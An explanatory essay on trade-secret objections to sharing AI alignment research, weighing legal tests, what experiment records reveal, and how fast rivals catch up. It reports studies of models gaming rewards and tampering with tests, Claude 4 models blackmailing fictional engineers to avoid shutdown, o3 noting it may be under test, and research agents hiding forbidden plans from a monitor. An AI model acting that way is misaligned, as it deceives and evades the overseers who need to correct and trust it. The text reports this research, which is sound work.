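# Trade-secret objections to sharing AI alignment research

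## What alignment research and trade secrets are

AI developers often decline to release the full record of their safety research, saying it would show others how they build their models. In late November 2026, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for the unredacted version of an outside evaluator's report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. On 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined, saying the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work.

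The case for refusing to share alignment research can be strong. A company at the frontier spends heavily to learn which data, training methods and order of steps produce a better model, and much of what it tries fails. Its alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and on detecting when those systems do not. They run their experiments on the same models with the same tools, so a complete account of their work would reveal much of what the company has learned. A competitor, a foreign state's laboratory or a developer who cares less about safety could use that account to avoid the same failures, and no court could undo the disclosure. On this view, a company that publishes everything in the name of safety may shorten the time left to make AI safe.

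### How developers build and test a model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what text should follow a given text. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs an enormous amount of text through the model in batches. After each batch, a program adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Before pretraining begins, engineers have to choose the architecture (the layout of the computation), the mix of data, how to clean the data and how long to train. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is a poor assistant.

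Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Developers usually begin with worked examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. Much of the competition between developers has recently shifted to post-training. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best score on the group's index of model ability began to climb about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the leading companies turned to reasoning models and put more weight on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these changes caused the acceleration, but it helps explain why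 companies guard their post-training methods.

Alignment researchers study this stage too, since a reward that teaches a model to finish a job can also teach it to cheat. Suppose a team suspects that a model rewarded for passing automated software tests will learn to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. The researchers take a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training, and duplicate it. They train both copies on the same tasks, but tampering earns the first copy the reward, while the grader catches it in the second. They save new checkpoints at intervals, give each one new tasks, including some unrelated to programming, and count how often the model cheats or lies about what it did. If the first copy cheats more than the second even on the unrelated tasks, the cheating has spread beyond programming.

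That finding can be stated in one sentence, but the experiment record (the code, configuration, data, checkpoints, transcripts, results and notes) is far larger, and it includes tasks and a grading scheme that the company may also be using to train the model it sells. Anthropic has had difficulty separating safety work from capability work in its own accounts. When it reported how much computing power went to safety research, it counted work that served both equally as capability work, according to a Reuters story published by KSL as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

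### The legal test

The U.S. Code's *Title 18* defines trade secrets in American law. Congress amended the definition in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which also gave owners a right to sue in federal court. The European Union's definition is in Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually known as the Trade Secrets Directive. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the European wording follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Under both definitions, which are nearly the same, almost any kind of information can qualify, including methods and code, if it is secret, it has value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

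Whether information is secret depends on what people in the relevant trade know. Under the directive, it must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the circles that normally deal with it. The American statute applies its test to people who could profit from the information. In AI, those are largely researchers at other developers, who all read the same papers, so a technique the field already uses is not a secret even if a company marks it confidential. A novel combination of known techniques may still qualify, even if every part of it is public, under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. This fits training recipes fairly well, since a developer may assemble one from published methods in proportions that nobody outside the company knows. In both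 Europe and America, the general skill an employee picks up on the job belongs to the employee.

A trade secret must have actual or potential value that comes from being secret. A method meets this condition more easily than a finding does. Suppose a company's new grading scheme reduces how often its model tampers with tests from 10% of attempts to 3%. A rival would gain little from knowing the 3% figure, but perhaps a lot from knowing the grading scheme. Hattingh (2026) makes a similar distinction in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, which discusses the developer xAI's lawsuit against a California law requiring summaries of training data. He observes that companies can more easily claim "nuts and bolts" details as trade secrets than general descriptions. In his example, a developer could admit that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses.

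The line between alignment research and trade secrets is not perfectly clear. The directive's recitals treat likely harm to the holder's "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value, and a determined lawyer might argue that this covers an embarrassing test result. Safety data can also be a trade secret. The agrochemical company Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed that much of it contained or related to trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects such data as property to the extent that state law recognises it as a trade secret.

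Reasonable steps include access limits and confidentiality agreements, and they need not be perfect. The Ninth Circuit notes in its commentary that prosecutors in a criminal case need not prove that the secret never got out. This element gives a cautious company a reason to redact generously, because regularly letting technical details slip into public reports could later count against it in court.

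There is no register of trade secrets, and no official examines a claim until a dispute reaches a court. When a developer turns down a request for its research, only its own lawyers have usually assessed the claim. (White wrote of "confidential information" and did not use the legal term.) Misappropriation requires that the owner did not consent, so neither law stops a developer from showing its own experiments to whomever it likes. The secret lasts only until someone else learns it, and rivals are free to discover the same thing independently or to work it out by taking apart a product they lawfully hold, though in Europe a contract may forbid taking the product apart.

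### Publication and confidential disclosure

The U.S. Supreme Court said in the Monsanto case that an owner who publishes a trade secret, or tells it to people who have no duty to keep it, loses the property right. European legislators said they wanted fast court orders because a holder cannot get back to its earlier position after public disclosure.

A secret remains a secret in law when its holder tells someone who owes a duty of secrecy, so companies can share secrets with employees and suppliers. Under the U.S. Code, a person who learns a secret in circumstances that create such a duty, and then discloses or uses it without consent, commits misappropriation. Article 4 of the directive likewise makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. Courts also rely on duties of secrecy. In a European trade-secret lawsuit, the judge can restrict the evidence to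 a small group, which must include at least one person from each side as well as the lawyers. Even the party accused of taking the secret can therefore see evidence about it, but must keep that evidence confidential.

Confidential disclosure still carries a risk, because the duty gives the owner a remedy after a breach but does not physically prevent one. An American court can order the recipient to stop, award damages, and add up to twice that amount if the breach was wilful and malicious, but it cannot make the information secret again. A reviewer may also later go to work for a competitor. A federal judge acting under the statute may not forbid the new job, and may attach conditions to it only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". These risks give a developer good reason to choose its reviewers carefully and keep their number down,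 but they fall well short of justifying having no reviewers at all.

### Who is asking, and what the developer fears

Whether sharing a file harms a company can depend on who reads it. Publication makes the file available to everyone, so a company cannot publish it for scientists and concerned citizens without also giving it to competitors.

Selected reviewers are a much smaller audience, bound by terms that the developer has negotiated with them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, while the public received a redacted one. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the Commons committee wanted to see in full, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had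 found most informative.

Public authorities (regulators, government institutes, parliaments) differ from both because they can sometimes compel disclosure and because their duty of secrecy usually comes from public law, not a contract the developer drafted. The European Union left in place any rules that require companies to give trade secrets to authorities, along with any confidentiality obligations those authorities already had. In the United States, a developer that gives research to a regulator can count on only as much secrecy as the governing statute offers. Between October 1972 and September 1978, pesticide makers could mark their submissions to the EPA as trade secrets, and the agency had to keep them confidential. In a case involving Monsanto, the U.S. Supreme Court held that breaking that promise could amount to a taking of property, for which the government would owe compensation.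 Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted earlier, when there was no promise of confidentiality, or later, when the statute allowed the agency to release much of it.

Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, answered that an argument against publishing material did not rule out showing it to his committee in confidence.

The harm a developer fears matters as much as who is asking. In the commercial version of the objection, a rival catches up without paying for the research. Shareholders bear that loss, money can in principle compensate for it, and it shrinks as the rest of the field works out the same methods. In the security version, a hostile state or a reckless developer gets a more powerful model sooner, and the public bears the harm. White's phrase about accelerating other developers fits either version, since faster rivals would concern both a company protecting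 its business and someone worried about the pace of AI.

The two versions call for different protections. A confidentiality agreement with a reviewer is a fair answer to the commercial worry, because any competitor who induced a breach would face a lawsuit. A lawsuit would not deter a foreign intelligence service, and the American statute applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is American or some act in furtherance of the offence took place in the United States. Protection against that threat depends on where the files are stored and who can copy them.

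The security version of the objection is also hard to reconcile with refusing to inform one's own government. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in 2025 that the government has a critical national security interest in protecting the trade secrets of the leading American AI companies, and an equally critical one in monitoring what those companies are building. She said it can pursue both at once. CSET, a Georgetown University centre for research on security and technology, published her testimony.

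### When AI does the research

Outsiders have always had to take some company research on trust, and the amount is growing because AI systems now do more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. KSL reported that the figure had been 1% in March and that AI had some part in more than 90% of the research.

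The estimate is uncertain because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also led work without doing it alone, as the company said it was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured. But the scale is hard to dismiss. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. In a sample week in July, 12% of the computing power used for AI-run research went to safety, compared with 6% for the company's AI research as a whole.

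Some of the safety findings that a developer now publishes come from experiments that an AI system designed, ran or wrote up, and the experiment's subject may be a closely related system. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They will need that access to check the AI system's work. A sceptic can question a human scientist about a doubtful result, and the scientist has a reputation to lose. If an AI agent misread or slanted its results, the evidence would be in the transcripts and logs, which are part of the same experiment record that developers say they cannot safely open.

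## What an alignment experiment reveals about how a model is built

An experiment record contains some information that a competitor would pay heavily for and some that it couldn't use. Unfortunately, reviewers need much of the valuable information to judge whether a finding is true.

### An invented study of reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model earns its reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. This often happens in programming tasks, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build these tasks. They find a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public software project, copy the whole project, and restore the copy to a point before the fix. The model receives a description of the bug and earns a reward if its repair passes hidden tests. But the fix may still be in the copied project's history, and a model that finds it there can earn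 the reward without repairing anything.

Suppose a developer is training its next model on 40,000 such tasks (the example and its numbers are invented). At step 2,000, staff notice that the model cheats on 12% of its attempts by looking up the fix or tampering with the tests. The alignment team makes two changes. A cleaning program removes leaked answers from the tasks, and a second model, the grader, reads each attempt and withholds the reward if it spots cheating. The team makes six copies of the step-2,000 checkpoint and trains each for another 1,000 steps, three with the changes and three without. It then tests all six on 500 new tasks that still contain leaked answers. The copies trained with the changes cheat 2% of the time and solve 56% of the tasks honestly, compared with 14% and 51% for the copies trained without them.

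A reader who saw only these figures could not tell whether to believe them. The model may have learned to cheat in ways that neither the grader nor the researchers notice, or the team may have tried thirty fixes and reported only the one that scored well by chance. A reviewer would have to examine the experiment's records to find out.

### What the record contains

**The starting checkpoint** is the most valuable file, since anyone who copies it has a half-trained commercial model. A reviewer would want to test it for habits that the team did not think to look for. Some findings require checkpoints, because the finished model alone can't show how a behavior changed during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) covers part of the reinforcement learning that made the company's o3 model more capable, before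 any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A reviewer can question a checkpoint without holding the file. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as "black-box" access, in which the evaluator sees what the model writes but not its internals.

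**Architecture details** matter much less to a reviewer of the invented study, because all six copies have the same architecture. They would matter in research on a model's internal workings. A rival could use them to estimate the model's size and running costs. They can also leak from seemingly unrelated files. Evaluators like to have log-probabilities, which show the probability the model gave each possible next word, so they can estimate how often a behaviour occurs without sampling thousands of answers. But Charnock and colleagues warn that someone can also analyse log-probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture.

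**The data mixture** is harder to leave out. Models in Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat and had no examples of the model using tools. A reader cannot assess that explanation without knowing something about the mixture. But a rival that knew the proportions of a successful mixture and how the developer cleaned it could save a lot of money.

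Anthropic disclosed a fair amount in a paper by Kutasov and colleagues, which describes a six-step procedure for producing conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. In the last step, Claude rewrites its answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 times higher. A competitor reading this learns where to focus its effort, although the researchers caution that undocumented implementation details may matter at other companies.

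**The reinforcement-learning tasks and the reward design** determine what the model learned to do, so a reviewer can hardly judge the invented study without them. The reward values fit on one line. In the programming experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the model got 3.0 for a correct program and 0.5 for code that compiled. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) gave 4.0 for passing the tests and 1.0 for setting out the reasoning in the right format. The tasks cost far more to make, and a rival that obtained 40,000 cleaned tasks with a working grader could start training on them at once.

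Outsiders have good reason to ask about the tasks. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but outsiders cannot verify this without seeing the environments.

**Optimiser settings** control how far each round of training moves the model's weights. One common setting is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In experiments on open models, Golechha and colleagues found that with a higher penalty, models more often wrote reasoning that appeared to work on the problem honestly and then cheated. In the invented study, a grader that relies on the model's reasoning could miss this cheating, making the measured rate too low. Settings that keep a very large run stable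 are expensive to find, though a rival with a different model and chips might have to adjust them.

**The compute used** lets a reviewer judge whether the comparison was fair. If the changed copies had more training than the unchanged ones, the extra training might explain the result. A rival could use the total to estimate what the run cost. Company-wide figures can reveal more. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of how a company allocates compute and which models it uses internally could expose its research strategy, or alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release.

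**Learning curves** plot a model's scores against the amount of training. They can show that cheating was rising again when the experiment stopped, which a final score alone would not reveal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, tracked two versions of the o3-mini model through reinforcement learning and measured how often each deceived users about its use of tools. The rate rose in the version that had learned to hack its reward and fell in the ordinary one. A rival would be more interested in the curve for success without cheating, because it shows how quickly training improves the model and when more training stops being worth the money.

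**Raw chains of thought**, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers, are among the best evidence of whether the model is trying to deceive its grader, and summaries are a poor substitute. The OpenAI researchers had to read extensively by hand to find that o3 had begun to use odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking or scoring it. But the same text contains a strong model's worked solutions to difficult problems, and a rival could train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

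**The code** ranges from a few hundred lines that assign rewards and count cheating to the software that coordinates training across a very large number of chips. A bug in the reward and counting code could produce the whole result, so a reviewer has to read it. The rest mostly interests competitors. Golechha and colleagues released their tasks, data and settings but withheld the training code, which they said was tied to internal infrastructure. They directed readers to a public software library that does the same job, which worked because their own code was built on it. A company with its own training system may have no such substitute to offer.

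**Failed runs** show how much searching a result took. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that its best score came from roughly 150 attempts and is therefore biased upwards, since some attempts will do well by chance. Companies seldom publish their failures, which rivals would like to see. Anthropic did publish a few in its work on blackmail, including two methods that other laboratories with the same problem can now skip. Its researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the test, which reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the model that scores answers in Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well.

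### Where the two lists overlap

Here is the record of the invented study, with each item set against what a reviewer and a rival would want from it.

| Item in the record | Needed to judge the finding | Useful to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rates on the 500 new tasks | Yes: they are the finding | No |
| Number of repeat runs and how much they varied | Yes: the gap could be luck | No |
| Step-2,000 checkpoint | Yes: to test for habits the team missed | Yes: it is a half-trained commercial model |
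| Architecture | No: all six copies share it | Yes: it shows the model's size and running cost |
| Data mixture | Partly: whether it included the published fixes | Yes: good proportions are expensive to find |
| The 40,000 tasks and the cleaning program | Yes: to see whether leaked answers remain | Yes: they are ready to train on |
| Grader's instructions and reward values | Yes: to see what the model could get away with | Yes: they would work on other tasks |
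| Optimiser settings | Yes: they may affect how openly the model cheats | Yes: they help keep a large run stable |
| Compute used | Partly: whether every copy had the same amount | Yes: the total shows what the run cost |
| Learning curves | Yes: cheating may have been coming back | Yes: they show when more training stops paying |
| Raw chains of thought | Yes: the model may be planning around the grader | Yes: they contain worked solutions |
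| Code | Partly: the lines that assign rewards and count cheating | Yes: above all the large-scale training system |
| Failed runs | Yes: to see how many fixes the team tried | Yes: they show what to avoid |

The reviewer needs at least part of ten of the thirteen lines, and those ten are also useful to the rival. This overlap makes it hard to protect trade secrets while giving the reviewer enough information. If the company held back everything a competitor could use, it would be left with two percentages and their margins of error.

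On some lines, though, the reviewer and the rival want different information from the same file. The reviewer needs to know that all six copies had equal compute, while the rival wants to know how much they had. A few hundred random tasks would probably be enough to check the cleaning program, but a rival would want thousands for training. The grader's instructions are a harder case, because a reviewer has to read them closely to find out whether a model could fool the grader, and could then write a similar grader for someone else.

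Developers are therefore right that much of this material is sensitive, and people who want far more outside scrutiny agree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls many safety-relevant details "legitimately confidential". It also argues that auditors should see training processes and compute allocation under secure conditions, because public information alone cannot show whether a company's claims are true.

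### Alignment methods that make models more capable

The overlap is worst when the alignment method also makes a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), researchers first developed the technique on simulated robots and video games, and all the leading laboratories now use it.

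RLHF turned pretrained models into useful assistants, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes it as core to the success of InstructGPT and ChatGPT. It also makes models less likely to insult their users, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes companies would want even if they had no interest in catastrophic risk. A full record of an early RLHF experiment would have been both an alignment study and instructions for building a chatbot.

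Customers pay for what a model does reliably, so a developer has reason to worry about sharing this information even if none of it adds to what a model can do. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already acquired in pretraining, which may be correct as an account of what happens inside the model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a largely technical paper, warns that progress in alignment could make it easier to build more capable models that people might misuse.

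OpenAI published a more recent case, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in June 2026. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) listed fifteen traits they wanted in a model, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested those traits in twelve fields, each with its own marking criteria. They then trained two models with the same amount of compute, one on only the usual reinforcement-learning data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and related behaviour, and significantly worse on three.

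In another version of the experiment, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. That model cheated less on impossible programming tasks, and its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better). The original mixture of all twelve fields also improved answers to medical questions, especially in factual accuracy and avoiding errors. Jagadeesh and colleagues took this as a sign of better judgement, since the model was not simply hedging or refusing more. A hospital choosing between the two models would regard it as an improvement in capability.

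OpenAI published enough about the 5% for a rival to attempt something similar. The paper calls the other 95% "standard RL data", which is enough detail for the main comparison because both models had it. Someone who wanted to know whether the method would work on top of another company's training would need to know what was in the 95%, which holds most of the commercial value.

Work on reward hacking also serves both alignment and capabilities. If a model passes a programming task by looking up the answer, the training teaches it nothing about programming, so capability teams want to stop the cheating too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, treats the problem as part of scaling up reinforcement learning. The team added examples of good conduct to an earlier stage of training. It also built a "hack agent" to search the tasks for leaks, and kept repairing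 the tasks until the agent could no longer find a way to cheat. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on making AI agents more capable, describes how a model working on Django, a popular web framework, retrieved the official fix from the project's history. The researchers then deleted the history that contained the fix, along with stray copies of the code, and isolated the test files so that the model's changes to them could not affect its score.

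These two capability papers describe much of what the cleaning program in the invented study does. A developer could still have a valuable secret in the tasks or in how well its own version works, but it would struggle to claim the general approach as a secret.

### When AI agents run the research

The record of an automated study also includes the researcher itself, in the form of the prompts, tools and agent code that produced the experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a team at Anthropic had nine Claude agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models, submitted the results for scoring and shared what they had learned. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained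 on correct answers. The agents closed 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

Little in this setup is specific to alignment except the score the agents were trying to raise. If someone replaced it with a measure of programming ability, the agents could work on improving that instead. Import AI's *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026), an issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, therefore treated the result as an early, tentative sign that AI research in general can be automated.

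A rival may then benefit most from learning how to organise the agents. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better when they decided how to proceed than when they followed a fixed workflow. Giving each agent a different starting direction helped a good deal. So did copying all the shared findings into every agent's workspace, which worked better than giving the agents a search tool. Chen and colleagues built a later system in which five agents shared a forum and began from a survey of existing research. On one problem, removing the forum cut the share of the safety gap that the agents closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the survey cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so these results are only suggestive. Chen and colleagues also found no benefit from giving their agents different starting ideas written by human researchers, so some of this knowledge may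 become outdated quickly or apply only to certain problems.

In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues warn that even a general description of how a company uses its agents could show competitors where in the training process the company relies on models, or alert them to a use they had not thought of.

Automation also makes the failed runs more valuable. Human scientists rarely write down everything that went wrong, but agents record it by default. Wen and colleagues call these logs "directly useful as training data" for future automated researchers. A rival that obtained the logs could therefore train its own agents on them.

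Reviewers also have more need of the logs. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 attempts by their agents and confirmed cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In a few, it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that approved its experiments. An AI monitor found these cases by scanning the agents' full working, including their chains of thought. Someone else would need to read the same material to check whether the monitor missed any.

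Both teams released code, which counts against any claim that automated alignment research is too dangerous to share, though they did most of their work on small, publicly available models. They disclosed less about Anthropic's own models. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas in the company's production training system, but it gave no clear improvement. Chen and colleagues had more success when they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version.

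That result is striking if 2,400 examples really achieved nearly as much as a much larger training programme. But the checkpoint had already been trained on some alignment-relevant data, and the paper gives few details of that training. A reviewer would want to know how much of the improvement depended on it, and could not find out without learning something about how Anthropic trains its commercial models.

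### Studies that reveal very little

Many alignment studies raise none of these problems. For example, researchers can test for reward hacking by giving a model programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that it can pass only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a set of such tasks called ImpossibleBench. If a researcher runs them on a released model, the record contains the tasks, the model's answers and the number it passed. A customer could have produced all of this, so a competitor would probably gain little from it, unless the developer adds raw chains of thought that it does not show to customers.

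Experiments that involve training can be equally harmless when the model is public. *It's Just a Small Weapon* trained gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released, and found that teaching it a good character beforehand did not stop it from learning to cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used four public models and reported the algorithm and the number of training tasks (1,461) and steps (500). Developers' own researchers also do this kind of work, as Chen and colleagues did in their main experiments. A company has little ground for calling a record of that work a trade secret merely because its employees produced it.

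These studies are less useful for explaining why a company's own model behaves as it does. An outsider with access to Claude 4 could have measured how often it resorted to blackmail, perhaps more thoroughly than Anthropic did. But the outsider could not have traced the behaviour to a shortage of tool use in the safety training without knowing what that training contained.

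## What competitors and foreign states could gain from it

Sharing research hurts a developer commercially only if a rival doesn't already have the information, uses it, and reaches a better model sooner as a result. The expected loss is the chance that a rival lacks the information and would use it, multiplied by the number of months it would save and the value of a month's lead. A developer with several rivals would calculate this for each one and add the results.

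### Two invented cases

Suppose the developer in the invented study of reward hacking publishes only its general finding, that cleaning the tasks and withholding rewards for cheating cut the cheating rate from 14% to 2%. Other companies already do similar things, so a given rival might have a 10% chance of learning something from this and acting on it, and that might save the rival a tenth of a month. If the developer instead publishes its full training recipe, with the data mixture, the 40,000 tasks, the grader, the optimiser settings and the failed runs, the chance might be 60% and the saving three months. If a month's lead is worth $500 million, the developer's expected loss is $5 million from publishing the finding and $900 million from publishing the recipe. All these numbers are invented.

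| | General finding | Full training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival lacks it and would use it | 10% | 60% |
| Months saved | 0.1 | 3 |
| Value of a month's lead | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected loss | $5 million | $900 million |

Sharing the recipe would cost a company 180 times as much as sharing the finding. That ratio stays the same whatever a month's lead is worth, so the value of the lead alone cannot justify treating findings like recipes. The company could argue that the finding is more useful than it looks. But even if the finding had a 30% chance of steering a rival away from a mistake that would have delayed it by half a month, the loss would be $75 million, a twelfth of the loss from the recipe.

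### How much of a lead comes from secret methods

A company without enough chips can make only limited use of a training recipe. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of computing power, methods shared across the field, and advantages particular to one company. At the frontier, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. The computing power used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing power.

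Company secrets mattered more for smaller, cheaper models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did, and that Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varied by a factor of about 40 between models from the same company, even after adjusting for release date. Some of those models were probably built for different purposes, but the spread suggests that even a company that knows its own methods cannot count on repeating its best result.

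These figures probably understate what secrets are worth today. The study left out reasoning models, which are produced by reinforcement learning, and much of what an alignment record would expose, such as tasks and graders, is part of that training. When the researchers added ten reasoning models as a check, frontier progress seemed to depend less on computing power, though it was still the largest factor. They also had to rely on outside estimates for some large proprietary models.

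The biggest known improvements in pretraining are public. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Google's researchers published both advances. But a study of known methods cannot rule out a large secret one. The study also found a total gain of about 3,360-fold, well short of an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

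Some improvements also save more computing power at larger scales, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out about the Transformer. A leaked improvement of this kind would help a rival with many chips more than one with few. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The rival best placed to exploit the leak may therefore be another large American company.

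### How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals often work out a method for themselves once they know it exists. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but came fairly close to reproducing it about seven months after its first results. The team's system scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for the original.

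Epoch AI compares learning that something is possible to the four-minute mile. Once one runner had done it, others believed they could too. On this account, a company gives away part of its secret by announcing a product. Companies accept that loss because they want customers, and it is hard to see why they should withhold a safety finding that is similarly general.

According to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for ten months. By contrast, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the better balance between model size and training text before Google DeepMind published it. OpenAI had also wrongly assumed that its competitors knew about its work on reasoning, so even a company with a secret may misjudge whether competitors already know it, and therefore how much it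 would lose by sharing it.

Even a short disclosure can harm the developer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explained that an important secret about training may take only a few sentences, or even one, to state. For example, a sentence naming the one change to the reward that stopped a model from cheating might save a rival weeks of work. Developers are entitled to check short summaries for such details, but most sentences will not contain any.

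Even a rival that understood a new method immediately would need time to use it. Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible length for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy everything they needed.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of how far followers trail the leading developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched each leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

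Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months. The lag in hacking ability is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute gives four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

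If a rival needs about four months to match a released model without seeing its recipe, having the recipe would save the rival at most about four months in reaching that level. A recipe for an unreleased model could save more because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach the same scores in private before they release anything. Experiment records should therefore quickly become less sensitive as they age, and a company needs a better reason to withhold last year's records than to withhold those of a model still in training.

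However, the comparison may overstate how close open-weight developers' own methods are to the frontier. Buck and Anders suspect that these developers trained heavily on the outputs of stronger models, which would raise their scores. These developers also withhold details of how they train their models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Evidently, companies that release a finished model still think it is worth keeping secret how to make the next one.

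### What a month's lead is worth

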